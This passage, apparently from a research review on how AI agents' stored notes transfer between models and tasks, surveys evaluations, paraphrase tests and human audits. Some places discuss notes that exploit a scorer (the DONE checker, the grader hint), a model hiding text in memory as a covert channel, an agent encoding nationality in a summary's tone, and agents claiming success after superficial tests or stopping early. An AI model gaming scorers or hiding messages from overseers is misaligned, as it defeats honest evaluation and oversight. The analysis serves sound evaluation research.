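
Kim, Kang and colleagues (*Memory Transfer Learning*, 2026) gave coding agents notes only from benchmarks other than the one being tested, to avoid copied answers. The notes were general insights, written with instructions to leave out specific files and details, and the agent saw three per task. The cross-model comparison used LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), SWE-bench Verified (fixing real repositories) and ReplicationBench (reproducing scientific results). The table gives average success across the three benchmarks, in percent.

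| Reader | No notes | Own notes | Another model's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 51.5 | 54.3 | 52.8 (from Qwen3-Coder), 51.8 (from DeepSeek V3.2) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.6 | 51.1 | 50.1 (from GPT-5-mini) |
| Qwen3-Coder | 40.2 | 41.3 | 41.3 (from GPT-5-mini) |

In every row, the average score was higher with another model's notes than with no notes. It was lower than with the reader's own notes, except in the Qwen3-Coder row, where the two tied. The differences are small, and the comparison has no confidence intervals. For example, DeepSeek's notes raised GPT-5-mini's average by 0.3 points, or about three more successes in nearly 900 attempts. That average combines a gain on LiveCodeBench with small losses on the other two benchmarks.

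Kim and colleagues suggest that notes may carry biases specific to the model that wrote them. Retrieval could also contribute, because the agent finds notes by writing a short plan and searching for similar text, and its plans may be more similar to its own notes than to notes written by another model.

They also used GPT-5 to classify why the notes helped the agent solve tasks it had failed without them. Only 5.5% of the contribution came from algorithmic strategies. Most came from working routines, such as inspecting the code before editing it and testing the result. This could explain why the notes transfer between models, since such routines are useful to any coding agent. But routines can also do harm. In some of the tasks that the agent failed only when it had the notes, it ran a superficial test of its own, took this as proof of success and missed part of the specification.

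Effects were also small and mixed in *ViLoMem* (2025), by Bo, Zhang and colleagues, who tested models on questions about images. For each reader, they replaced the notes from its own attempts with notes from the attempts of two other models. These notes raised accuracy by between half a point and 5.7 points compared with no memory, and changed it by between −0.8 and +1.4 points compared with the reader's own notes.

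| Reader | Benchmark | No notes | Own notes | Other models' notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | MMMU | 74.2 | 77.3 | 78.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | MathVista | 74.3 | 76.9 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | MMMU | 76.0 | 79.4 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | MathVista | 83.7 | 85.0 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | MMMU | 65.5 | 69.9 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | MathVista | 77.8 | 77.9 | 79.2 |

MMMU has 1,050 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and no difference between a reader's scores with its own notes and with other models' notes is clearly more than noise. Bo and colleagues conclude that stronger models' notes help the smallest model. But according to their setup, the same two large Qwen models generate the notes for every reader, so the swap may have changed whose mistakes the notes describe without changing which model wrote them. A reader's own store grows as it works through the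 benchmark, so it has no note about a question before the first attempt. If the reader received the other models' finished stores, there may also be leakage, because those stores could include advice on the question it was answering.

Larger gains have come from giving a weaker model the notes of a stronger one. In *Spatial Memory Agent*, notes from a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model raised the score of a 27-billion-parameter one from 54.1% to 63.5% on one spatial reasoning benchmark and from 53.0% to 56.5% on another. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), notes written by GPT-6 Astra more than doubled the success rate of Gemini 3.8 Flash on robot tasks. However, the notes did not include everything that made Astra successful. Astra always closes the gripper fully on an object it has lifted, so it never wrote this down, and the other models did not learn to do it.

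### Rewriting notes for each reader

*Rosetta Memory* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest advantage for a model's own notes. Seven models each wrote notes on questions that require combining several facts, with instructions to record evidence but not the answer. Each model then answered the questions from every model's notes. Answers were scored by F1, which measures their word overlap with the correct answer. Models scored 13.7 points higher with their own notes than with other models' notes on HotpotQA, and 25.9 points higher on 2WikiMultihopQA, a similar benchmark. Each model counts equally in the own-notes and other-notes averages, both as writer and as reader, so this gap can't arise just because some models write or read better than others.

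Yang, Shen and colleagues then passed the notes through two small trained models. One uses a description of the writer to put each note into a standard form, and the other uses a description of the reader to adapt the note to that reader. After this, a model no longer did better with its own notes (the gaps were −0.4 and −0.2 points), and average F1 nearly doubled on both benchmarks. On HotpotQA, it was 29.7 before the rewriting and 57.3 afterwards, while the 2WikiMultihopQA scores were 38.8 and 75.1.

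A large gap between a model's results with its own notes and with another model's may therefore come from presentation problems that a rewrite can fix. A reader's poor result with the original notes doesn't show that only the writer could use their content.

However, the rewriting did more than translate the notes for a different reader. The published averages imply that it also raised the scores of models reading their own notes, by about 15 points on HotpotQA and 14 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Some rewritten notes include an instruction to give only a short answer, which raises F1 by cutting extra words. The rewriting can also add facts. In the paper's worked example, it adds a film director's birth year, taken from a retrieved passage, that was marked as missing in the original note. The grid also used only 34 questions per benchmark, and the notes were not kept from one question to the next.

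The two trained models can also depend on each other. On HotpotQA, the full system scored 65.8 in the main experiments, compared with 53.1 for accumulating the original evidence and notes. It scored 60.4 without the trained reading step and 45.5 without the trained writing step, which is worse than having neither. On 2WikiMultihopQA, each step helped on its own. A component trained alongside a particular writer can therefore lower the score when it receives text from another source, even if nothing is hidden in the notes.

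### What a gain or a loss shows

If a different model performs better with the notes, at least some of their effect doesn't depend on a convention private to the writer and its usual reader. The evidence is stronger if the new reader comes from another developer and improves about as much as the original reader. If the new reader improves only a little and the original improves a lot, most of the effect remains unexplained.

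Even a large gain doesn't show that the notes improve real performance. If a note records that the checker looks only for the word DONE, every reader that understands English can exploit it. Notes can also shift several readers' behaviour in the same direction. In *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave agents both answerable and unanswerable questions. On average, notes raised the rate of acceptable responses to unanswerable questions, such as declining to answer, by 11.3 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.9 points for Qwen3-235B. But both models lost more than two points of accuracy on the answerable questions. Scoring only for caution would have shown a gain for both. Tan and colleagues also found that notes often transferred more readily between these models than between datasets.

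A loss is harder to interpret. Tablan and colleagues cite *MemCollab* (2026), which found that another model's notes can make a reader score lower than it would with no memory, because the notes mix task knowledge with the writer's stylistic shortcuts. But a loss may also occur because the reader is too weak to apply good advice or too strong to need it. *REM* (2026) gave the same memory to five coding agents. The three weakest gained between 1.0 and 4.1 points from one form of the memory, while the two strongest scored lower with every form, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. The proposed explanation is that the memory displaced the reasoning of agents that would have found the bug unaided. Each model ran only once, so the pattern across models is more informative than the individual figures.

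Some losses occur because the writer left something out. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B take notes on 48 artificial histories and answer questions from each other's notes. The answers were random codes, so neither model could know them from training. Llama's accuracy was 9.9 points higher with Qwen's notes than with its own, while Qwen's was 13.3 points lower with Llama's notes. This is probably because the notes differed in quality. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes retained 85.6% of the required evidence and Llama's only 64.5%. Goyal and Ray attribute 80% of the accuracy lost with notes to facts missing from them. The results did not support the hypothesis they had planned to test, that changing the writer lowers accuracy by more than five points on average over both directions.

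When the writer instead had to record facts in a fixed structure of subject, relation and value, swapping writers changed accuracy by only 0.04 points. A fixed structure leaves less room for personal style, and probably for private conventions too. But it can hold only the kinds of facts it was designed for, so it is less suitable for lessons about how to do a task.

The choice of reader can also matter far more than the choice of writer. *ContextFact* (2026) tested all 25 combinations of five writers and five readers on questions about long conversations. With its main method, changing the writer moved accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 points, while changing the reader moved it by 6.8 to 8.1. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) found that different readers of the same store do well on different types of question, which an average can hide.

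Before treating a loss as a sign of hidden content, an experimenter can check the more ordinary explanations.

| Possible reason for the loss | Check |
|---|---|
| The reader is too weak to apply the advice | Give it a clear version of the same advice written by a person |
| The reader doesn't need the advice | Compare tasks that it usually passes without notes with those that it usually fails |
| The format is unfamiliar | Put the notes into the format that the reader uses for its own |
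| The advice suits only the writer | Look for advice about tools or weaknesses that the reader doesn't share |
| The notes leave out necessary facts | Give the reader the original record |
| The notes rely on a private convention | Paraphrase them and test the original reader again |

### Paraphrasing the notes

To paraphrase a store, another model rewrites every note, keeping the facts and advice but changing the wording, order and layout. If the original reader depends on a code in the wording, its score should fall even though a person would say the notes mean the same thing. The rewriting model should be neither the writer nor the reader, because either might recognize the code and preserve it.

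A fall in the score is not enough, since paraphrasing can also lose facts. Testing an outside reader on both versions helps to separate the two effects. Let A be the original reader, B the outside reader, S the original notes and P the paraphrased ones. The quantity of interest is

[V_A(S) − V_A(P)] − [V_B(S) − V_B(P)]

If paraphrasing only lost facts, both readers should do worse. Suppose A falls from 80 to 65 and B from 70 to 68. A's drop is 13 points larger, which suggests that A was using something in the wording that B was not. This test works only if the original notes helped B, because otherwise B has no gain to lose. With independent runs, it also takes about four times as many episodes as comparing two versions of the notes for one reader with the same precision.

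Ordinary paraphrasing can change many of a reader's answers, even when nobody has tried to hide anything in the notes. In a separate experiment, Yang, Shen and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini rewrite each set of notes up to four ways while preserving names, numbers, dates and relations. Six models then answered questions from each version. On average, at least two versions led the same model to different answers on 30.0% of HotpotQA questions, 20.8% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 71.3% of questions on MuSiQue, a harder benchmark. The automatic check for preserved meaning was loose, so some rewrites may have lost facts, and some answers might have changed even if the model had read the same text twice. A paraphrase test therefore needs several paraphrases of each note, repeated runs with the original and a careful check that the paraphrases keep the facts.

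Paraphrasing also can't remove influence that comes from the facts in the notes. Any faithful rewrite would keep the note about DONE, along with any message conveyed by the writer's choice of facts. Paraphrasing is better suited to cases like the MONA loan experiment, where the agent encoded the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. Rewriting the summary in a neutral tone would probably have removed the signal.

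*StegoMemory* (2026) shows that a model can hide text in stored memory when instructed to, so notes can serve as a covert channel. It also found that most of the hidden text that gets lost is lost while the system is storing it. It doesn't show whether a writer and reader trained together for a higher score would start using such a channel without instructions, which is the possibility that paraphrasing is meant to test.

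## Testing the notes on new tasks

Testing whether notes apply beyond the tasks that produced them requires held-out tasks, which weren't used to write, select or tune the notes. Giving the notes to another model on the original tasks isn't enough, because that model could copy answers from them. How much a gain on held-out tasks shows depends on how similar those tasks are to the original ones.

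### Four distances from the original tasks

| Test tasks | Example for the invoice agent | What a gain shows |
|---|---|---|
| The same tasks again | The same exports and the same requests | The notes hold something useful about these tasks, possibly just the answers |
| New tasks of the same kind | New exports from the same tool | The notes hold facts or methods that apply across such tasks |
| Another domain | Sorting hotel bookings by arrival date | The notes hold advice that doesn't depend on the original subject |
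| A changed environment | The same tool after an update that puts the month first | The notes still help when some of their facts may be out of date |

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) draws the first three distinctions and warns that, without them, an agent can appear to have learned something general when it has only reproduced the nearest stored case. The test in a changed environment comes last because the notes still look relevant there, although some may now be false. All four tests use the same scorer, so a note about what the scorer checks for could raise the score in any of them.

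A gain on repeated tasks is the weakest evidence. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that when a task closely resembles a stored one, agents often produce output very similar to the stored record. An agent can therefore do better on repeated tasks by copying what worked before, and it can also copy its mistakes.

Repeated attempts also raise the score without any notes. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 87 command-line tasks, with up to four attempts at each. After each failure, the system wrote notes for the next attempt. The agent solved 53 tasks, compared with 30 for an ordinary agent with one attempt. But an agent that retried up to four times with a fixed starting memory solved 51. Writing notes between attempts gained seven tasks and lost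 five, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.77).

A gain can also extend to tasks that look new but have the same answer. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-4B-Thinking a worked solution to a programming problem, then tested the model on tasks with five levels of similarity to that problem. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

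| Test problem | No example | Worked solution in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The same problem | 26 | 65 |
| The same problem, solved in another programming language | 24 | 57 |
| The same problem with an entirely new story | 29 | 63 |
| A different problem that uses the same type of algorithm | 24 | 17 |
| An unrelated problem | 22 | 10 |

The example helped a great deal when the underlying solution stayed the same but did harm when the solution changed. Changing only a task's story therefore doesn't make it a new task. The experiment used 64 original problems and complete solutions, not an agent's notes. The experimenters also chose the example, whereas a retrieval system might have left it out for an unrelated problem.

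### Freezing the store and reserving the test tasks

The experimenter has to freeze the store here, as in an ablation, because notes written during the first test task could help the agent with the second.

Continued learning is also worth measuring, but separately from performance with frozen notes, because the results can differ. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) gave an agent the notes from another user's tasks in a different domain. With those notes frozen, accuracy averaged 75.0% over two such transfers, compared with 72.0% without memory. When the agent could update the inherited notes, it did about as well as an agent that had started with an empty store.

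Tasks used to choose between notes are no longer held out either, even if the writer never saw them. Suppose ten stores are all worthless, and each one's measured effect on success has a standard error of five points. The highest-scoring store will appear, on average, to raise success by 7.7 points, because choosing the highest score favors lucky measurements. On fresh tasks, its average measured effect would be zero. This is why Randomized Block Curation keeps its practice tasks separate from its final evaluation. The same problem arises when a developer uses test scores to set the number of retrieved notes or to decide when to stop adding to the store.

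### New tasks of the same kind

Yu and colleagues separated these roles when they tested Recuris, a system that revises an agent's memory in rounds. They used 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, where an agent handles returns, exchanges and other requests from simulated customers. Before any run, they set aside 16 tasks for writing revisions, 12 for screening them and 86 for the final test. A separate agent read the failures on the 16 tasks and wrote a revised memory package. The agent being tested ran on doubao-seed-2-0-pro and attempted each of the 86 tasks four times with each package. It succeeded 54.1% of the time with the starting package, which contained no learned notes.

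| Run | Package | Gain on the 86 test tasks (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Round 1 | +9.0 | 1.5 to 16.6 |
| A | Round 2 | +11.9 | 4.7 to 19.2 |
| A | Round 3 | +11.9 | 4.7 to 18.9 |
| B | Round 1 | +10.5 | 3.8 to 17.2 |
| B | Round 2 | +10.8 | 3.2 to 18.3 |
| B | Round 4 | +3.8 | −2.3 to 9.9 |
| C | First admitted | +10.5 | 3.5 to 17.4 |
| C | Second admitted | +17.4 | 10.5 to 24.4 |
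| C | Final | +9.3 | 1.5 to 17.4 |

Eight of the nine packages gained between 9.0 and 17.4 points. The other, from Run B's fourth round, had a fault that kept the agent from retrieving the package's contents on any test task. When Yu and colleagues ran the starting package twice, the two scores were identical, but the interval for the difference was about seven points either way, so differences of a few points between packages are weak evidence that one is better.

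The 17.4-point gain is probably an overestimate, because it is the best of several results on the same test tasks. If the eight working packages were equally good, noise of this size would put the best one almost four points above their average of 11.4. A developer who took the last package from each run would have gained 11.9, 3.8 and 9.3 points. Yu and colleagues also report a 23.3-point gain on all 114 tasks, but that includes the 28 tasks reserved for writing and screening.

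Screening on only 10 to 14 tasks poorly predicted which packages would help. Scores from two runs of an unchanged package could differ by about 12 points on these sets. The screen rejected Run A's second package because its estimated gain of 6.2 points had an interval from −8.3 to 22.9. That package then gained 11.9 points on the 86 test tasks.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from notes. A Recuris package contains skills, which are notes in the sense used here, along with a format for tracking progress within a task, rules for when to retrieve a skill, and checks on whether each step is complete. In a separate comparison on all 114 tasks, adding only the skills raised the success rate by 2.0 points (95% interval −4.0 to 7.9), while adding only the progress tracking raised it by 23.9. Adding skills to the progress tracking raised it by another 1.5 points (−2.4 to 5.7).

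Yu and colleagues also left various skills out of one package and retested it on the 86 tasks. Success changed by −2.3 to +1.7 points, and they conclude that the skills are redundant with one another. But the comparison on all 114 tasks suggests that the skills may contribute little. The test is good evidence that a package built from 16 tasks can help on new ones, but much weaker evidence that its written lessons are why.

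The gain also depended on whether the test tasks still contained failures that the package could fix. Yu and colleagues tested two series of packages on airline tasks that each series had not used, 25 for the first and 29 for the second. Neither series produced a measurable gain. The agent already succeeded on 73% of the tasks in the first test and 81% in the second, and most of the failures worth fixing were in the writing and screening sets. The agent used its memory on only 15 of the 25 tasks and 13 of the 29. A moderate gain could also go undetected in samples this small.

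*Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Reddy, 2026) reports a simpler test of a system called TraceRetain. An agent using gpt-5-mini stored summaries of its attempts at 100 household tasks in ALFWorld. With the store frozen, it then attempted 50 new tasks of the same kind, retrieving up to five summaries for each. It solved 39 without memory (78%, 95% interval 65% to 87%) and between 47 and 49 with it, depending on the rule for which summaries to keep. With memory, it also needed only 10 to 12 steps on average, instead of 21.

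Reddy reports p < 0.001 for each comparison with no memory, but p-values that low aren't possible with these counts. Even if memory never turned a success into a failure, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.002 for 49 successes and 0.008 for 47. The gain is still unlikely to be chance, although it comes from one run in each condition. The agent without memory had solved 87 of the 100 original tasks, so the 50 new ones may have left more room for improvement than usual. No condition replaced the summaries with unrelated ones, so the test doesn't show whether the agent used the summaries' content or just benefited from more examples of how to act.

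Open-ended work may benefit less from notes. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested whether notes from earlier research tasks helped on four later tasks about energy systems. Matched notes gave Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol almost no gain over having no memory. Four tasks are too few to rule out a benefit, but there was no sign of a large one.

### Repeated tasks compared with unseen tasks

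Many evaluations mix repeated and new tasks in one average. *Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in a study of five simulated users and seven coding agents, including Claude Code with Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. Each user-agent pair attempted scheduled tasks over three rounds, and the system wrote notes after each round. In the second round, 149 of the 171 attempts were at tasks that some pair had already tried in the first.

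One version of the memory was private, so each pair could read only notes from its own attempts. Another put all notes in a single store that every pair could read. The table gives each version's percentage-point gains over no memory in the second and third rounds, with three runs combined.

| Who had attempted the task before | Attempts | Private notes | Shared notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pair | 195 | +12.3 | +12.3 |
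| A pair with the same user or the same agent | 389 | +3.9 | +14.7 |
| Only pairs with a different user and a different agent | 308 | +1.6 | +8.9 |
| Nobody | 52 | −5.6 | 0.0 |

Private notes raised success by 12.3 points when the same pair had already tried the task (p < 0.01) and lowered it by 5.6 points when nobody had. The loss amounts to about three attempts out of 52 and was not statistically significant. If about 12% of attempts changed outcome, as in a later test of the same kind of memory, the standard error of that loss would be roughly five points.

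The other rows give a better estimate because a pair with private notes can't read anyone else's, so a task that only other pairs have tried is still new to it. The last three rows combined show an average gain of about 2.3 points over 749 attempts. Private notes helped much less on tasks that were new to the pair, but there is no good evidence that they did harm.

Wang and colleagues also froze the stores and tested them on 20 tasks that no pair had seen. Each of the seven agents attempted every task in each of three runs. Private notes raised the success rate by 6.2 percentage points, as 39 attempts changed from failure to success and 13 from success to failure. This result is significant if every attempt is independent, but 20 tasks provide less evidence than the number of attempts suggests. The gain was 8.5 points on tasks from benchmarks the agent had seen before. On tasks from other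 benchmarks, it was 3.0 points and not significant.

Some of that gain may not come from knowledge of the tasks. Each simulated user had preferences about a summary document, such as its filename and date format. Telling agents only these preferences raised their success on the tasks themselves by 3.1 to 5.0 points. The private stores retained most of the preferences, so they may have helped partly in the same way.

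A third test assigned tasks at random from a pool of 546. On 526 attempts at tasks nobody had tried before, private notes added 2.5 points, which was not significant, and shared notes added 5.5. The full system, MIXUA, controls which users and agents may read each note. It added 10.1 points. Notes can therefore help on new tasks, but the large gain from private notes in the scheduled test depended on tasks being repeated.

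### Notes from another domain

*Use and Disuse* (2026) tested whether frozen notes help in a different domain. With some methods, notes from household tasks in ALFWorld helped an agent with simulated science experiments. Notes from answering questions on HotpotQA helped little with checking factual claims on FEVER, where an agent without memory scored 59.3%, most scores stayed close to that, and the best was 61.8%. Kim and colleagues found that mainly working routines carried over between coding benchmarks.

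In the study of unanswerable questions, transferred notes changed how agents responded but didn't reliably improve their decisions. Tan and colleagues had four memory methods each build a store from 200 questions. They stopped updating the stores, then tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B on 400 questions from a different dataset, half of them answerable. An agent should answer the answerable questions, but decline or ask for clarification when a question rests on a false premise or concerns something that doesn't exist.

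The methods, models and datasets gave 32 combinations. Acceptable responses to unanswerable questions became more common in 26 of them, but accuracy on answerable questions fell in 21. Tan and colleagues' joint score, which weights accuracy at 0.7 and acceptable responses at 0.3, rose in only 17. In one of the others, DeepSeek's rate of acceptable responses rose from 65.3% to 72.3% while its accuracy fell from 64.3% to 59.5%, so the joint score dropped by 1.3 points.

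Notes from the same dataset were not much better than notes from a different one. On the two datasets that allow a direct comparison, same-dataset notes raised the joint score by an average of 0.5 points, while notes from the other dataset lowered it by 0.5. Most changes in the joint score were under three points, which is small for a test with 200 questions of each type, even averaged over three runs. So the evidence that agents became more cautious is stronger than the evidence that their overall performance changed.

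### Notes that help in only one place

A note that fails to transfer may still be worth keeping. In the invoice example, the note about dates adds 20 points for the small model on exports from the original tool and costs 15 points on exports from a tool that writes the month first. If a share q of future tasks uses the original tool and the rest use the other one, the note's value is

20q − 15(1 − q) = 35q − 15

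The note's value is positive when more than about 43% of the tasks use the original tool. If the note names that tool and the agent ignores the note on all other tasks, its value becomes 20q, where q is the share of tasks that use the original tool. This is never negative, so failure on the other tool's files is a reason to add a condition to the note rather than delete it.

Wang and colleagues give an example of a narrow fact that was useful. While working on a programming task in Dart, one agent learned that Dart's file errors already belong to the type of exception the task required, so it didn't need to define a new one. Another agent, working for a different user, later received the same task. It failed all three runs with the same error when it had no memory, but passed all three when it had the note. A test in another domain would not have shown this benefit.

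Such facts are useful only if they reach the right agent. Wang and colleagues also created tasks where each agent needed its own build setting (a choice about how to compile a program) and another agent's setting would fail. They limited retrieval to about one note from each part of the store. Agents passed 89% of the builds when each had a separate section in the store. When those notes were in the shared section, each with a condition naming its agent, agents passed 40%, and 14% of builds used another agent's setting. With the normal retrieval limit, the pass rates were 93% and 85%, so most of the problem was that other notes filled the limited space and the right one wasn't retrieved.

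Local facts can also go out of date. Recuris, TraceRetain and the multi-user study tested notes with the same tools and rules that were in place when the notes were written, so their results don't show how notes perform after those tools or rules change. To test this for the invoice agent, we would update the export tool to put the month first, keep the requests the same and run the agent with and without its frozen store. An agent that follows the old note would do worse than one without notes, while an agent that checks the file first should lose little. A loss would show that the note needs updating, but the note would still have added 20 points before the tool changed.

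## Human audits of entries

In a human audit, people check individual notes against evidence. For example, someone who knows the export tool can spot the outdated note about dates by reading it, without running the agent. An audit can show what is wrong with a note and how to repair it, but it doesn't measure V(S) − V(∅).

### Four separate questions

A single quality mark for each note hides faults that need different repairs, so it is better for an auditor to ask four separate questions. The examples come from the invoice agent, whose tool writes dates with the day first.

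| Question | Where the auditor looks | A note that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Is the note true? | The tool's documentation, or a fresh test | "The export tool writes the month first." |
| Does the source episode support it? | The agent's actions and what the environment returned | "The tool changed its date format last year," after an episode with one file |
| Is its scope right? | The conditions in the episode, and cases where they don't hold | "All export tools write the day first." |
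| Is it about the task, not the scorer? | The task instructions and a description of the scorer | "Mention date conversion, because the grader looks for it." |

The answers to the audit questions can differ for the same note. Suppose a tool writes the day first, but the only date in the episode was 04/04. A note that the tool writes the day first would be true, but the episode doesn't support it. The note can stay, but the writer guessed, and its next guess may be wrong. A note about the scorer can be true, well supported and correctly scoped, so auditors need a separate question to find it.

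### Running the audit

Auditors need the source episode, so the store has to record which episode each note came from. This information is easy to lose. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that IBM uses in its products. When an early version merged similar lessons, it rebuilt each record from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including the number of lessons behind the merged note.

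Two auditors should label every note independently, answer each question with yes, no or "can't tell", and point to the evidence. They should not see which model wrote the note, how the agent tagged it, its measured effect or the other auditor's answers. An auditor who knows that a note lowered the score will look harder for a fault. Adding a few notes with known faults shows how many faults the auditors catch.

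Benchmark builders have developed useful procedures for similar work. Before the main review for *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory, annotators labelled a trial sample of 100 groups and settled the disputed items one by one. Models could flag suspected errors but not decide whether they were real. In *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (2026), reviewers who resolved disagreements judged the source evidence before looking at the annotators' answers. Others later relabelled a sample without seeing the original judgements.

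The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of notes on which the auditors agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each auditor marks a random 5% of notes as faulty, they will agree on 90.5% of all notes, but κ will be zero. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026), which checks model-written autobiography against the record, warns that agreement is easy to reach when one label is rare, and that raters can agree because they share an error. For example, two auditors who both misremember the date format will agree perfectly, but both will be wrong.

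Auditors should calculate κ for each question before they discuss their answers. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators reached 0.83 working independently and 1.0 after resolving every disagreement. Only the 0.83 measures reliability. The annotators checked every action and claim in 20 long research episodes, which took each of them 25 to 50 hours. At that rate, two people checking 60 notes, each against a full episode, would need a combined 150 to 300 hours. Reading only the relevant steps takes less time but may miss evidence elsewhere in the episode that contradicts the note.

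### What direct audits have found

Few published studies seem to have had people check an agent's stored notes directly. The most detailed audit is in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The agents learned only from failed attempts, without being told the outcome, on tasks that the same model had already failed three times. Three paid annotators saw the task, the failed episode, the agent's reflection and the resulting entry, and looked for four kinds of error. The table gives the percentage of ALFWorld entries with each kind. Evo-Harness is a system that compiles lessons into general strategies and specific procedures.

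| Error | Example | Qwen3.5-27B, ReasoningBank | Qwen3.5-27B, Evo-Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats a mistake as a success | An agent ran out of steps after searching ten drawers, then recommended exhaustive search | 41.3 | 29.9 | 21.2 |
| Blames the wrong cause | An agent chose a category with a similar name, and its note missed the mismatch | 46.5 | 38.6 | 31.0 |
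| Loses a condition | "Go back before a new search" became "always go back" | 32.6 | 31.5 | 25.7 |
| Gives a harmful instruction | Transfer the customer after three failed explanations, even if repairs remain | 35.5 | 36.2 | 23.9 |

These rates are high, but the conditions were harsh, and stores that also include lessons from successes may have fewer errors. Zhao and colleagues do not report how well the annotators agreed or how many entries they reviewed. Their percentages on the τ² customer-service tasks are consistent with samples of only 37 to 47 entries, so those rates could be off by about 15 percentage points either way.

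The note about transferring customers influenced at least two later episodes. In one, the agent was about to guide the customer through a setting when it cited the note and transferred the call, leaving six required actions undone. In the other, the agent confused the customer by describing internal commands as menu items, then gave that confusion as its reason for a transfer. Zhao and colleagues point out that they did not rerun these episodes without the note, so they can't say that the agent would have succeeded without it.

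Other checks have been narrower. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) analyzed errors in stored accounts and reported a "sandwich" purchase that appeared nowhere in the conversation. The most common error was a missing transaction, which an auditor can find only by working out from the episode what the store should contain. Two people reviewed 200 of 4,277 stored items for *Better with Experience* (2026), but they sorted the items into categories and did not check whether they were true.

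*RoboHarn-Evo* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-6 instead of people to judge a robot's stored knowledge, starting with a pool of 24 correct, 12 incorrect and 4 unverified entries. A model may be a useful first filter, but letting it grade its own notes is risky. Asadolahi and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed 31% of its own wrong answers in a memory of factual questions.

### A wrong rule with many episodes behind it

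IBM's system extracts up to three lessons from each episode and merges near-duplicates into a single guideline. Each guideline's support count is the number of lessons merged into it. Jayaram and colleagues had expected a lesson derived from many episodes to be safe to trust.

On AppWorld, one guideline with high support was to "loop until fewer than the page limit are returned" when a programming interface returns a long list one page at a time. This works if the agent knows the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the interface's default was 5. When the first page had only five items, the agent concluded that it had reached the end of the list. It missed every later page and failed a task that it had passed without the guidelines.

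Jayaram and colleagues rewrote the guideline by hand to instruct the agent to set the page limit explicitly and continue until a page came back empty. The agent then passed the task, and success on the hardest group of tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%. That rise is about four tasks, and they treat differences of fewer than about five as noise. Passing the original task is also weak statistical evidence, because about 32 of 168 tasks changed outcome between identical runs with one of their models. The diagnosis is convincing mainly because the default page size explains exactly how the agent went wrong.

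Jayaram and colleagues conclude that support measures how often the agent meets a situation and draws the same lesson from it, not whether the lesson is correct. One model wrote all the lessons, so they can share an assumption that no episode has tested. For example, the original rule works whenever the whole list fits on the first page, so many successful episodes could support it without exposing the fault.

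The rule was stated too broadly, since it is correct when the agent knows the page limit. An auditor who checked only whether past episodes supported the rule would probably have approved it. Asking what must be true for the rule to work, and then checking the interface's documentation, would have given an auditor a good chance of finding the problem.

### Notes from lucky successes

Notes can also be wrong because the agent succeeded by luck. On WebArena, the correct answer to some tasks is "N/A", because nothing matches the request. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent that stops early and returns nothing can get the same credit as one that searches carefully and finds no match. In one case, the agent took a single action, left a necessary check unfinished and returned an empty answer, which the scorer accepted. A note writer that sees only "success" may record stopping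 early as a good way to do the task. The agent will then stop early on tasks where there is something to find.

Hippo uses a model to separate genuine successes from lucky ones before writing notes. To check the model's labels, two people reviewed 200 episodes that the scorer had accepted. The sample had 20 episodes that the model had labeled genuine and 20 that it had labeled lucky from each of five websites. The reviewers agreed with each other on 195 of the 200 (κ = 0.95). After Song and colleagues removed the five disagreements and one inconclusive case, the model matched the human labels on 183 of 194 episodes (κ = 0.89). Of the 94 remaining episodes that the model had labeled lucky, the reviewers also labeled 86 lucky.

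The human auditors judged 46% of the 194 sampled episodes to be lucky. This isn't the rate across all accepted episodes, because half the sample came from episodes the model had flagged, and it had flagged only 412 of the 7,937 accepted. If the sample represents that larger set, weighting each website's results by its numbers of flagged and unflagged episodes gives a rate of about 7%. A third of this estimate comes from only three lucky successes that the model missed.

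When Song and colleagues replaced the model's labels with plain success or failure, the agent's success rate fell by 1.8 to 8.5 points, depending on the website. The largest drop was on the map site, which had the most flagged episodes. But the change also removed the model's written diagnoses of failed attempts, so lucky successes may not account for the whole drop. The human audit covered episodes, not notes, so it doesn't show how often a lucky success produced a bad note.

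### What users notice about an agent's memory

Developers who use an agent every day can misjudge which of its notes it applies. In *MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 132 people built two rental websites with a coding agent. One group had automatic memory, another had a text file that they and the agent could edit, and the third used MemoSync, which prompts the user to review proposed notes and shows which ones the agent uses in each turn.

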